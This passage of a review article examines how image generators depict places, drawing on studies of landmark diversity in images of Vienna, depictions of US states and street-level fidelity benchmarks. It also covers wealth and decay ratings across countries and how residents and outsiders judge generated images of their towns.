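The ordinary Hill number treats a second church as being just as different from the cathedral as an opera house is. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, object to this in ecology, where six species of barnacle would count as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their version gives each pair of categories a similarity, *z*ᵢⱼ, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). It then uses a weighted share for each landmark, which also gives partial credit for images of similar landmarks:

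*s*ᵢ = Σ *z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ (summed over *j*)

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ^(*q* − 1))^(1/(1 − *q*))

Liu and colleagues measured the similarity between two landmarks using Wikidata, a free database that sorts things into classes. They counted the links on the shortest path between the landmarks and divided 1 by one more than that number. For example, St. Stephen's is a Catholic cathedral, which is a kind of church building, and the Karlskirche is a church building, so the two are three links apart and have a similarity of 0.25.

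For GPT Image 1, the cathedral's weighted share is 0.967 + 0.25 × 0.033, or 0.975, and the Karlskirche's is 0.033 + 0.25 × 0.967, or 0.275. Using these weighted shares lowers the effective number of landmarks at order 1 from 1.16 to 1.07.

Similarity weighting can lower the Hill number but not raise it, because every landmark is fully similar to itself and its weighted share can't be smaller than its ordinary share. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on diversity measures for machine learning, lists a related requirement that diversity should fall when similarities rise. One sentence in the Vienna paper wrongly describes the Hill number as always smaller than the weighted version. In that paper's own results, the Hill number has a maximum of 6, while the weighted version's maximum is less than 3.5.

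Much of that drop comes from the similarity scale, although Liu and colleagues interpret it as evidence that many of the landmarks were similar in type. In their published table, the lowest similarity for any pair is 0.20, which is the score for the cathedral and the river Danube. With that minimum, the weighted number can never exceed 5, even for a model that drew a thousand different landmarks equally often. Six equally common landmarks with a similarity of 0.20 between every pair would score only 3.

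The database also has no information about appearance. It gives the pair of Schönbrunn and the Belvedere, both baroque palaces, the same 0.20 as the pair of the cathedral and the river. The unweighted numbers are therefore easier to interpret, as long as readers remember that they don't account for similarity at all.

### Newer models are not consistently narrower

Liu and colleagues list the landmark they identified in each session, so the models can be compared directly. The effective numbers below are calculated from those lists at order 1, using only images with an identifiable Vienna landmark.

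| Model | Year | Images with an identifiable landmark | Cathedral in foreground | Different landmarks | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 2022 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2.49 |
| DALL·E 3 | 2023 | 27 | 22 | 3 | 1.77 |
| GPT Image 1 | 2025 | 30 | 29 | 2 | 1.16 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini | 2025 | 30 | 19 | 4 | 2.55 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2025 | 30 | 18 | 4 | 3.02 |
| GPT-4o, calling GPT Image 1 or Mini | 2024 (GPT-4o), 2025 (image models) | 30 | 21 | 6 | 2.91 |

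The cathedral was the most common landmark in every model's images. Variety fell from DALL·E 2 to GPT Image 1, then rose with GPT Image 1.5. All of these models predate ChatGPT Images 2.5, which could show more or less variety.

Liu and colleagues report that DALL·E 2, the oldest model, had the highest Hill number at orders above about 1. But a third of its images showed no identifiable Vienna landmark. Some were mosaics of tiny pictures or misspelled the city's name, and others looked like Milan Cathedral, Brussels Town Hall or the Fisherman's Bastion in Budapest. The published ranking matches a calculation that counts these ten failures as a fifth landmark, which raises DALL·E 2's effective number of landmarks from 2.49 to 3.48. Failed images shouldn't count as variety in how a model shows Vienna, and without them GPT Image 1.5 is more varied than DALL·E 2.

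Liu and colleagues also did not count landmarks in real photographs of Vienna, so their figures don't show how far the models exaggerate what photographers already do. It would be surprising if 97% of photographs of the city had the cathedral in the foreground, but 60%, the figure for GPT Image 1.5, is harder to judge. The wording of the request also encourages landmarks. Someone who asked for "a residential street in Vienna" might get more varied images, or might still get the same street with a cathedral in view.

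### Why revised prompts varied more than the pictures

GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 both revise the user's prompt before generating an image. Liu and colleagues compared the first landmark named in each revised prompt with the one in the foreground of the image, and found that the landmarks varied more in the prompts. The effective number of landmarks at order 1 was 3.03 in GPT-4o's prompts and 2.91 in its images. For DALL·E 3, it was 2.08 in the prompts and 1.77 in the images.

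These differences are small and depend on the Danube, which was the first landmark named in six of GPT-4o's prompts and seven of DALL·E 3's but was never the main landmark in a picture. The river is easy to mention first in a description of Vienna, but in a picture it usually needs a building to make it recognisable. Without the prompts that name the Danube first, the revised prompts would have been less varied than the images for both systems.

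In five sessions, four with DALL·E 3 and one with GPT-4o, the prompt named no identifiable landmark. All five pictures still had St. Stephen's in the foreground, so the image models evidently added it without being prompted to.

This can be consistent with the finding by Urman and colleagues that prompt revision makes pictures more clichéd, because they tracked stereotyped vocabulary and left out landmark names, while Liu and colleagues tracked only landmarks. A system could name the cathedral, the opera house and the Danube in turn and still describe every scene as baroque, bustling and full of trams. Urman and colleagues also compared pictures made with and without revision, while Liu and colleagues compared revised prompts with the pictures made from them.

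The Vienna data allow a rough comparison with and without revision. GPT Image 1 showed the cathedral 29 times when it received the request directly, and GPT-4o's sessions, which involved revision, produced it 21 times. Revision may have introduced more landmarks. However, GPT-4o's pictures came from either GPT Image 1 or the Mini version, and Mini showed the cathedral only 19 times without revision, so a difference between image models could explain the whole gap.

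### Models that can distinguish Vermont but draw "USA" as a city

A model may produce a narrow set of pictures of a place even if it has learned more than one version of it. Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, tested this in the United States with two open models from 2024, FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They asked each model for 150 photorealistic street-view photos of each state, each state capital and "USA", for a total of 15,150 images per model.

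They converted the images to embeddings and measured the distance between each pair of places. The measure, called the Fréchet distance, considers both the average image and how much the images vary. If a single number could describe each image, the formula would be

distance = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

If two places had averages of 10 and 7 and standard deviations of 4 and 2, the distance between them would be (10 − 7)² + (4 − 2)² = 13. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the full formula also accounts for how those numbers vary together.

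The models had learned a fair amount of American geography. When Beneduce and colleagues grouped the states by the distance between their images, FLUX.1-schnell's pictures of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed one group. Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed another, along with West Virginia. Stable Diffusion's groups were somewhat different, but they also tended to contain neighbouring or similar states.

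The pictures of "USA" were much closer to those of some states than others. For FLUX.1-schnell, the distance from the "USA" pictures was 332 for New Jersey and 2,595 for Hawaii. For Stable Diffusion, it was 414 for Illinois and 3,353 for Arizona. The pictures of Alaska and Nevada were also far from those of "USA" in both models. Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the models reduce the country to a metropolitan stereotype, even though they can draw deserts and small towns when a prompt names the right state.

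The example pictures of "USA" show a metropolitan scene, but judging by the distances, FLUX.1-schnell's default may be closer to an ordinary downtown in a green, temperate part of the country. Its five closest capitals were Madison, Raleigh, Jackson, Nashville and Little Rock, all closer than Atlanta or Denver. California, which has several of the country's largest cities, ranked 46th of the 50 states, far behind Mississippi and Kansas. Stable Diffusion fits the metropolitan description better, with Indianapolis, Austin and Boston as its closest capitals.

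Large distances from Hawaii and Arizona are also weak evidence of narrowness. A representative set of American streets would contain few Hawaiian ones, so its average would still be far from Hawaii's. It would also vary more than pictures of any one state, which would increase its distance from every state. A more direct test would be to mix pictures of all 50 states and check whether the "USA" pictures vary as much as the mixture.

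The default also appeared when Beneduce and colleagues ran FLUX.1-schnell with classifier-free guidance set to zero. This doesn't rule out guidance as a cause, because the training that lets the model produce an image in only four steps may have built in a similar effect.

Errors in images of small US state capitals may matter more to someone picturing an unfamiliar place. FLUX.1-schnell gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European-looking architecture, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia buildings in an ancient Greek style. Beneduce and colleagues suggest ambiguous names as one cause. Frankfort and Montpelier each differ by one letter from the names of much larger European cities, Frankfurt and Montpellier, and the prompts didn't name the state. Adding "Vermont" to the prompt might well fix the images of Montpelier, but the user would first have to realise that the architecture was wrong.

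### Comparing generated cities with Google's photographs

Landmark counts and distances between generated images can't detect that kind of mistake, because measuring geographic accuracy requires real photographs of the place requested. In an early attempt, *Place identity*, Jang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used DALL·E 2 to generate 20 images for each of 64 cities, including Vienna and Hong Kong. They compared each image with the top 30 Google Images results for the city's name and kept its three closest matches. The similarity score for these matches averaged 0.575, where 1 means the images are identical.

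They also asked 30 people to rate one pair of images per city on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.4, a little below the midpoint, with Chicago highest at 5.0 and Seoul lowest at 2.4. The human and computer scores were only weakly correlated (0.23), and the correlation was not significant at the 5% level. Each city's rating depended on a single pair, so an unrepresentative pair could have moved a city far up or down the list.

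The results for Tokyo show a deeper problem, which is that this comparison can give accurate images a low score. Tokyo's similarity was low partly because DALL·E 2 generated plain streets in daylight, while Google's results included many night scenes. An image of a neon-lit crossing would probably have scored higher. Jang and colleagues describe the generated streets as mundane and suggest that they may reflect a lack of local character, but much of Tokyo consists of mundane streets, and most of its residents see them in daylight.

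Jang and colleagues count a generated image of a generic Sydney street, without the Opera House or Harbour Bridge, as a failure to capture the city. The image has a nonsensical street sign, "Hork Str Sox", which is an error, but most real streets in Sydney have no view of the Opera House. If the reference photographs are themselves clichés, an image can score high for fidelity by repeating a stereotype.

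Jang and colleagues found more encouraging evidence when they compared cities. Images of the same city were generally more alike than images of different cities, and Kyoto, Abu Dhabi, Cairo and Johannesburg stood out most, so DALL·E 2 had learned something specific about them. Jang and colleagues suggest that it captured each city's character, but Cairo would also stand out if the model drew the same pyramid for every request.

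### The right city but the wrong street

*GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) used more ordinary photographs and a much harder test. It covers 112 blocks, each a stretch of a named street, in 25 cities. Its reference photographs, about 68 per block on average, show everyday roads and shopfronts. They come from Mapillary, a website where volunteers upload street-level pictures, often from phones or dashboard cameras.

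Tan tested six open models: SDXL, from 2023, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.1-schnell, PixArt-Σ and HunyuanDiT, all from 2024. Each model made four images of each block from a prompt naming the street, neighbourhood, city and country. Tan compared the images' embeddings with those of photographs from the requested block, two other blocks in the same city and two blocks elsewhere. Tan also set aside four real photographs of each block and put them through the same test.

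| Compared with photographs of | Real photographs of the block | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| The requested block | 0.734 | 0.451 |
| Another block in the same city | 0.557 | 0.449 |
| A second block in the same city | 0.526 | 0.426 |
| A block in a city with the same driving side | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| A block in a random other city | 0.204 | 0.150 |

Generated images were about three times as similar to photographs from the right city as to those from other cities. Within the city, they matched the requested block barely better than another block (0.451 versus 0.449), while the difference for real photographs was clear (0.734 versus 0.557).

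Tan also checked how often an image was closest to the right block. This was true of 86% of real photographs and 40% of generated images. Random guessing among the five candidates would be right 20% of the time, but a fairer baseline is 33%, the score for a model that always drew the right city and chose among its three blocks at random. The generated images scored only slightly higher than that, so they show only a little detail specific to individual streets.

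The successes were also unevenly spread across blocks. If every image had an independent 40% chance of succeeding, all four images for a block would miss about 13% of the time, but all four missed 47% of the time. One likely explanation is that a model draws much the same street for every block in a city, so it succeeds when the requested block happens to look like that street. Some blocks may also be easier to draw.

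### What extra location details add

Tan compared prompts that named only the city and country with prompts that also named the street and neighbourhood. Adding the street and neighbourhood raised the images' similarity to the photographs from about 0.46 to 0.50, and all six models improved. These scores are on a separate scale, which compares the average of the four generated images with the average of the photographs.

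Most of that gain did not depend on the names being correct. When Tan substituted the street and neighbourhood names of a different block, usually one in the same city, similarity fell by only 0.011, less than a third of the 0.036 gain. Any street name may prompt a model to draw a more ordinary street, even if the model has learned nothing about the street named. Accuracy in identifying the block was about five percentage points higher with the correct names than with the wrong ones.

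Adding the block's latitude and longitude raised similarity by 0.004, with gains in only 14 of the 25 cities. Tan supplied the coordinates as text, which these models were not built to interpret. A model that takes coordinates as a separate input, or one that looks up photographs of the location, might do much better.

The generated images scored 0.50, while four real photographs of other streets in the same country scored 0.71 and four from anywhere in the benchmark scored 0.33. The generated images therefore contained useful information about the place, but someone curious about a particular street in Mumbai would get a better idea of it from a few random Indian street photographs than from an image generated with the street's name. Part of the difference may come from the polished look of generated images, since the embeddings can also reflect photographic style.

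Software that checks whether an image fits its prompt offers little help. Tan used CLIP, a common model that scores how well an image and a text match, to predict which sets of four images would all be closest to the requested block. The predictions were barely better than chance, at 0.508 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the quarter of sets with the highest CLIP scores, 46% contained no image closest to the requested block, almost the same share as among all sets.

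Astolfi and colleagues found that keeping only the images that best match a prompt leaves a set of images that are more alike. Tan's results suggest that this filtering wouldn't make the images look any more like the real street.

### A benchmark without night or rain

Tan's benchmark tests everyday accuracy well but is poorly suited to detecting the cyberpunk cliché. Every prompt asked for daytime and clear weather, the four models that accept a list of things to avoid were told to avoid night scenes, and the reference photographs were all taken in daylight. A model that would normally show Tokyo with neon and wet pavements had little chance to do so, and Hong Kong is not among the 25 cities.

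Coverage is uneven too. Tokyo has ten blocks, while Nairobi has one, with 38 photographs. Tan acknowledges that informal settlements and the outskirts of cities are underrepresented. A generated street in Nairobi could get the same low similarity score for looking too poor, too rich or just different from that one block.

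## Wealth, decay and crowding in images of different countries

In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured wealth and decay directly in 160,000 images from four open models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1-dev). Each model made 250 images for every pairing of 16 countries with ten everyday subjects: backyards, bags, cars, chairs, cooking pots, dogs, houses, plates of food, shopfronts and stoves. Every prompt followed the pattern "a photo of a car in Nigeria", so the results concern the models rather than users' own impressions.

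### How GeoDiv scores an image

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts both images and text, to score each image from 1 to 5 for affluence and maintenance. Affluence refers to the whole scene, from impoverished (1) to luxurious (5), and maintenance refers to the condition of the subject, from severely damaged (1) to excellent (5). A clay pot on muddy ground in Nigeria received 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance, while a dusty sports car in Egypt received 5 for affluence and 2 for maintenance.

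The scales overlap more than these examples suggest. In the instructions for human raters, the lowest level of affluence includes dirt, disrepair and broken infrastructure, so a poor but tidy street is hard to rate.

To measure variety, language models wrote multiple-choice questions about each subject and its background, such as whether a house has a flat or sloped roof. Gemini answered them for every image. The researchers then calculated how evenly the answers were spread, using the order-1 Hill number (the effective number of categories) and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1:

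score = (exp(*H*) − 1) / (*n* − 1), where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of images with answer *i*, and *n* is the number of answers on the list. The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common.

The rescaling only partly achieves its aim of making questions with different numbers of answers comparable. Suppose that 77% of the cars in a set of pictures stand on dirt and 23% on a paved road. The effective number of answers is 1.71. If the list contains only those two answers, the score is 0.71 / 1, or 0.71. If it also contains grass and tiles, which never appear, the score for the same pictures is 0.71 / 3, or 0.24.

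GeoDiv includes both versions of this question. One asks whether the car is on a paved or unpaved surface, and the other offers four kinds of road or terrain. Most questions about subjects have two possible answers, while every question about backgrounds has at least three. This probably explains part of the finding that backgrounds varied much less than subjects (0.31 compared with 0.44). Real photographs showed a similar gap. Comparing countries or models is safer because the questions stay the same.

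### What the human checks covered

Basu, Singh and colleagues checked Gemini's answers on 240 image-question pairs against answers from three people per pair. Gemini matched the majority answer 87% of the time for subjects and 85% for backgrounds.

Three people in each of 14 countries rated 40 images of their own country for affluence and maintenance. The correlation between Gemini's ratings and the human averages was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order. Agreement varied by country, and for maintenance the correlation was 0.80 in India but only 0.37 in the UK.

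These correlations support comparisons within a country more than between countries. If Gemini had marked every Indian scene one point too low, it would still have ranked the Indian scenes correctly, and no rater judged more than one country. The researchers also couldn't find raters for Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody from Nigeria checked its ratings, even though it was one of the countries rated poorest. Findings about particular details, such as dirt roads, are easier to trust because they don't depend on how harshly Gemini scores scenes.

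### Which countries looked poor

India, Nigeria and Colombia had the lowest ratings, averaging 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK had the highest, at 3.53 and 4.30.

Across the four models, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. Several models surrounded Nigerian houses with bare earth and American ones with grass. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave British and American stoves several burners, and Indian, Nigerian and Egyptian stoves only one.

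Affluence ratings varied more by model than by country. Across all countries, Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 2.41 and FLUX.1-dev averaged 3.82, a wider gap than the one between the poorest-looking and richest-looking groups of countries. Ratings for houses in Nigeria also differed widely between models.

| Model | Affluence | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.18 | 3.81 |
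| FLUX.1-dev | 4.15 | 4.99 |

Someone who has never been to Nigeria would get opposite ideas of how people live there from these models, and neither would be reliable. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew run-down rural houses, while FLUX.1-dev drew large houses with lawns, porches and chimneys, although few homes in a hot country need a chimney. Images rated as highly affluent can therefore show a different stereotype, in this case a Western suburb.

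FLUX.1-dev's polished images still showed some signs of poverty. Cars were usually on paved surfaces, but in images of Nigeria and Egypt they were more often on unpaved ones.

### Polished, repetitive and unlike real photographs

FLUX.1-dev had the lowest overall variety of the four models, and Basu, Singh and colleagues describe its images as polished but too similar. The images were alike mainly in how well maintained things looked, with a variety score of 0.15 because almost everything looked new. Stable Diffusion 3.5 varied slightly less than FLUX.1-dev in subjects (0.40 compared with 0.42) and backgrounds (0.28 compared with 0.32).

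Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest model, had the most variety, but its stoves were often distorted. Damaged or misshapen objects can raise a diversity score, as DALL·E 2's failed pictures of Vienna did.

India had the lowest overall variety of the 16 countries (0.34) and Egypt the highest (0.41). Richer countries tended to have slightly less varied images, but the correlations with GDP were only about −0.3. With 16 countries, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

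Repetitive images can still be accurate. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's images, 88% of British houses were brick and 99% of Egyptian houses were stone. The British figure may be close to the truth, since brick is common in Britain, but the Egyptian figure is probably badly wrong because much of Egypt's modern housing is concrete and brick.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same questions to GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by people in many countries. The photographs were more varied than the generated images in their subjects (0.60 vs. 0.44), backgrounds (0.42 vs. 0.31) and maintenance (0.61 vs. 0.34), but only slightly more varied in affluence. The set contained no photographs of India or the United States, so it can't show how far the models distort either country.

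The photographs and the generated images also differ in setting, which could affect how rich a scene looks. Only 4% of the photographed cooking pots were outdoors, compared with about three-quarters of the generated ones. A model may place pots outdoors because a kitchen shelf gives few clues to the country, and an open fire on bare ground is an easy way to show the location. This idea is untested, but it would help explain why cooking pots were among the poorest-looking subjects.

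More variety doesn't always mean a closer match to reality. Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of cars in Indonesia scored 0.85 for variety, while the real photographs scored 0.49. The photographs mostly showed ordinary mid-range cars. The model also generated old and dilapidated ones, and its images averaged 1.9 for affluence.

### From Wenxin to the current commercial models

Researchers noticed this divide between countries soon after image generators became popular. Ye (2023), in *Generative AI May Prefer to Present National-level Characteristics of Cities*, tested Wenxin Yige, an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu. Ye prompted it in Chinese for 500 street views each of "economically developed", "economically underdeveloped", "modern" and "traditional" cities, without naming a country. Ye used these images to train two programs, one to separate developed cities from underdeveloped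 ones and the other to separate modern from traditional. Ye then generated 100 street views for each of 25 countries and used the programs to sort them.

More than 80% of the images for each developed country counted as developed. Cities in North America and Oceania mostly looked modern, while those in developed European countries mostly looked traditional. For Latin American countries, 50% to 75% of images counted as developed and most as traditional. For China and Japan, 75% to 80% of images counted as developed but 30% to 40% as modern. For African countries and the other Asian countries, fewer than half the images looked developed and fewer than half looked modern.

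The sorting programs don't measure real development, because they learned the categories from Wenxin's pictures. A street counted as underdeveloped if it resembled what Wenxin drew for that word, which was usually disorderly and run-down. The method does show which countries Wenxin drew that way. Sorting errors are unlikely to explain the results for Africa and Asia, because on test images the program mistook seven of 50 underdeveloped streets for developed ones and never the reverse.

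Ye objects that 14 of the 20 countries with the most skyscrapers are developing countries. That is good evidence against depicting Asia without modern cities, but large countries have more buildings of every kind, and the number of skyscrapers is weak evidence of what an ordinary street looks like.

The pattern is less clear in newer models. *Exposing Blindspots* found that, averaged across subjects, images of India, Nigeria, South Korea and China did not lean consistently towards traditional or modern, and images of Kenya leaned traditional in only one of five models. However, its subjects included clothing and sport as well as streets, and a traditional scene is not necessarily a poor one.

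Other early evidence comes from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Journalists reveal major pitfalls of generative AI's stereotyped defaults* quotes a 2023 test by the news site Rest of World, in which most of the generated images of New Delhi's streets showed pollution and litter. Dezeen's *Contrasting Midjourney images of Rio de Janeiro* compares two images whose prompts differed only in the words "favela nearby". The image made without those words showed old but well-kept apartment blocks and a child playing, while the image made with them showed a dirty, derelict building. A favela is an informal settlement, and having one nearby doesn't make an apartment block derelict. A single pair of images can differ by chance, but the example suggests that mentioning a poor district in passing could affect the whole scene.

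No published audit appears to have measured wealth or decay in places drawn by the commercial models of 2025 and 2026. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested such models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, but it examined the people in emergency scenes. Its overall bias score was 24.63 for the OpenAI model, 17.55 for Google's and 36.66 for the open model FLUX.1-dev, which GeoDiv also covered. Results from open models may therefore overstate the problem in commercial ones, although a model that varies the people it draws could still place them all in poor surroundings.

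*Culture in Action* (2025) found that newer open models were still less faithful, less varied and more prone to exaggeration when depicting social activities in the Global South than in the Global North. The gap in faithfulness was small for Qwen-Image, a 2025 model, which scored 0.55 for the Global South and 0.60 for the Global North.

### Are generated cities overcrowded?

A city can look overcrowded because it has too many buildings or too many people. Basu, Singh and colleagues found dense buildings in the background of 57% of the Indian images but only 17% of those for the United Arab Emirates. Yet in every country and model, most backgrounds had few or no people or vehicles, even behind cars and houses.

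This is evidence that models don't add crowds to images by default, but they may still do so in street scenes. The prompts asked for objects, and people who photograph a car or a house usually wait for passers-by to move. But a request for "a street market in Mumbai" itself implies a crowd.

Informal evidence also suggests that AI-generated images of quiet places show few people. Ionescu (2023), in *How AI Envisions American Neighborhoods*, noted "a marked absence of people" in a set of Midjourney pictures of American neighbourhoods. Most of the pictures showed single-family homes with cars parked at the kerb, and a photographer might not see many people in such areas either.

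Beneduce and colleagues got more built-up scenes from the prompt "USA" than from many state names, so a user who names only a country may get a busier-looking place than one who names a region within it.

Crowds can also come from prompt revision, as in the Vienna example, or from the user's own impression, as with P5 in the workshop run by He and colleagues. Guidance could exaggerate crowds in cities known for them, but it would add few people to a street in a quiet provincial town.

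Overcrowding seems more likely to be a cliché of certain cities and kinds of scene than a general fault of generated images, but the evidence so far is thin. No published study appears to have counted the people in generated street scenes. Tan measured the share of each image occupied by eight features, including buildings, vehicles and signs, but not people.

A useful test would count pedestrians in generated and real pictures of the same streets at fixed times of day. It would have to cover markets and residential streets in both famously crowded cities and quiet ones. Running each prompt with and without automatic revision would show whether the added words produced the crowd. The researchers would also need to count buildings separately, since a narrow street between towers can feel crowded even when empty.

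### What the pictures should show

Calling 77% dirt roads too many requires some idea of the right number. Basu, Singh and colleagues considered whether ideal images would show affluence and good upkeep or the full range of conditions, and chose the full range because it is more inclusive. Their diversity score goes further, as it is highest when all five levels of affluence are equally common.

No country has equal shares of homes at all five levels of affluence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a country's homes are impoverished, 25% low in affluence, 45% moderate, 20% high and 5% luxurious. A model that reproduced this mix exactly would score 0.69 for diversity. A model that divided homes equally among the levels would score 1, although it would quadruple the shares of impoverished and luxurious homes. The score also ignores the order of the levels, so an even split between low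 and moderate homes scores 0.25, the same as an even split between impoverished and luxurious ones. A score close to zero is therefore a useful warning sign, but an even spread is a poor target.

One alternative is to match the real distribution, which depends on what one counts. Much of the length of a country's road network may be unpaved, while most of its cars are on the paved part. Images of "a road in Nigeria" would then need to show unpaved roads more often than images of "a car in Nigeria". Counting photographs would give another proportion. Many countries have a housing census, but there are hardly any statistics on how littered a typical street is.

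Variety is wrong when history or the prompt settles a detail. Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024) describes Midjourney pictures of the colonisation of Africa in which the British colonisers and King Leopold II of Belgium were Black. It is unclear whether Midjourney had adjusted its model to vary people's appearance or the model associated Africa with Black people. Either way, showing the colonisers as Black made the pictures less accurate and hid who had colonised whom.

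Residents could set the standard instead, as they did when Basu, Babu and Pruthi asked people how well images reflected their own surroundings. Residents can supply details that no census records. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study with participants from South Asia, one participant noticed that pictures of Pakistani cities showed old open markets but no upscale ones. Another, from India, objected to pictures that made the villages of indigenous Adivasi people look dirty. The participant did not deny that some of these villages were poor, but said that their homes were clean and beautiful. A model could correct this by making the homes look better kept but no wealthier, so maintenance and affluence are worth measuring separately.

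But residents disagree with each other, and someone in a wealthy district may know little about a poor one across the city. People may also prefer a flattering picture of their country. Raters in Lagos, for example, might like FLUX.1-dev's spotless suburban houses even if such houses aren't typical there.

For people who want to know what an unfamiliar place is like, the most defensible default is to show wealth, decay and crowding about as often as they occur there. Residents from different districts and income levels would be the best judges of details that statistics don't cover. Even with this default, someone who asks for one image of a Nigerian street and gets a dirt road can't tell how common such roads are.

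## Who can recognise a wrong picture of a place

A resident can check a generated picture of a town against the town itself. In a 2026 study in *Technology in Society*, the geographer Junghwan Kim and colleagues asked residents to judge images of three cities (Washington, D.C., Virginia Beach and Richmond) and of Blacksburg, a town of about 45,000 people that is home to Kim's university, Virginia Tech. An earlier study of 64 cities by Jang, Kim and colleagues relied mainly on similarity to Google's photographs. In both studies, the researchers generated the images themselves with DALL·E 2.

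Virginia Tech reports that 129 people rated how realistic the images looked and how well they captured each place's identity. The images showed five features that the planner Kevin Lynch thought people use to form a mental map of a city: landmarks, districts, paths, edges such as waterfronts, and nodes such as busy squares.

ScienceBlog's *Small Towns Are Vanishing From AI's Imagination* reports that images of landmarks averaged 5.0 for Blacksburg and 7.07 for the three cities, on a scale from 2 to 10 that combines the two ratings. The differences largely disappeared for the other four features. The cities were therefore more recognisable mainly because of their landmarks, and a picture of an ordinary street in Richmond may have been about as generic as one of a street in Blacksburg.

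The images of Blacksburg had the right sort of hills and greenery, but none of the university buildings were made of Hokie Stone, the local rock used all over the campus. Some buildings had odd shapes that matched nothing in the town, and one image included what looked like a lake that doesn't exist. Someone who didn't know Blacksburg would probably have seen a believable college town in the mountains.

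People who had lived in Blacksburg for at least five years rated AI-generated images of the town more harshly than newer residents did. Kim thinks they noticed more errors because they knew the town better. That is the most likely explanation, though long-term residents may also be older or more attached to the place.

Most participants were recruited through Virginia Tech, and they were disproportionately young and male. If many of them knew Blacksburg better than the other places, they may have judged it more strictly, which would exaggerate the gap in scores between town and city. But stricter judging should also have lowered the scores for Blacksburg's districts and paths, and those scores were similar everywhere.

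In WHRO's *AI may have limitations when illustrating smaller, rural cities* (2026), Kim said that the model does worse on rural and low-income areas, and suggested that limited news coverage leaves fewer pictures of them online. This is plausible, but a comparison of four places can't separate the effect of a town's size from that of its income or news coverage.

ScienceBlog concludes that people who have never lived in a place are the least able to spot errors. The study did not test this, since even the newest residents of Blacksburg had seen the campus.

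### How outsiders decide what looks typical

An earlier study compared insiders with outsiders, but its insiders came from the same part of the world rather than the same town. Hall, Bell and colleagues collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia for *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024). In one task, annotators looked at a photograph or a generated image of a bag, car, cooking pot, dog, plate of food or shopfront and ticked every region where they thought similar objects could be found. They did the same for the background. One person from each of the three regions judged each image.

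People from a region were more likely than outsiders to say that a real photograph taken there could have come from there. The results for generated images were more mixed, perhaps because the two groups tended to accept different kinds of images. In the examples, insiders more often accepted images with few local features, such as a plain bag or a car on a nondescript street. Outsiders more often accepted stereotypes, including basic cooking pots for Southeast Asia, meat and potatoes for Europe, and rural scenes with crude infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia.

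Hall and colleagues also asked the annotators how they had decided, and received 23 replies. People in all three regions often mentioned stereotypes. One person in Southeast Asia looked for places that were "classy or elegant" when judging whether a scene was European, and someone in Europe associated Africa with undeveloped houses and rudimentary tools. Others relied on their own experience, media portrayals of a region or a Google image search.

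The paper gives a figure of 0.72 for the theme of stereotypes and 0.60 for media portrayals, which a reader could mistake for the shares of respondents who mentioned them. They are values of Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how well the three researchers who sorted the replies agreed about which ones contained each theme:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

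If the researchers had agreed 90% of the time and would have agreed 64% of the time by chance, kappa would be 0.26/0.36, or 0.72. Kappa could have that value whether few or many annotators relied on stereotypes. Hall and colleagues dropped themes that scored below 0.6, so the media portrayals theme only just qualified.

Looking for stereotypes can help an outsider work out which place a picture shows, but not whether the picture is typical of that place. In an invented example, suppose 10% of houses in one region stand on stilts, compared with 1% in another, and 60% of houses in both are concrete. If a picture of a house is equally likely to come from either region, stilts raise the probability that it comes from the first to 91%, while concrete leaves it at 50%. Stilts are a strong clue to where a house is, even though 90% of houses in the first region don't have them. Guidance makes neon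 more likely in pictures of Hong Kong in much the same way, because neon helps distinguish the city from other places.

The annotators could have ticked all three regions for a plain bag, but outsiders seem to have chosen a region only when they saw some sign of it. Someone who judges pictures of an unfamiliar city the same way will tend to trust a clichéd image and doubt one that shows an ordinary street.

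The comparison is limited because these regions are very large. The African annotators lived in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, so a person in Cairo counted as an insider for a street in Lagos. Each image had only one judge per region, so a disagreement over a single picture could also come from personal taste. Annotators sometimes did not recognise cooking pots even in real photographs taken by people in their own region.

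### Residents who disagree about the same picture

More recent work lets residents explain more fully what is wrong. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, generated 312 images with Google's Gemini, running each of 13 prompts three times for each of eight countries. The prompts covered subjects such as a breakfast, a birthday party and a person in a named city. For each country, a researcher from that country and two or three other people from the same culture judged the results, with 16 outside evaluators in all. They wrote down what they expected before they saw the images, rated each one and then discussed them as a group.

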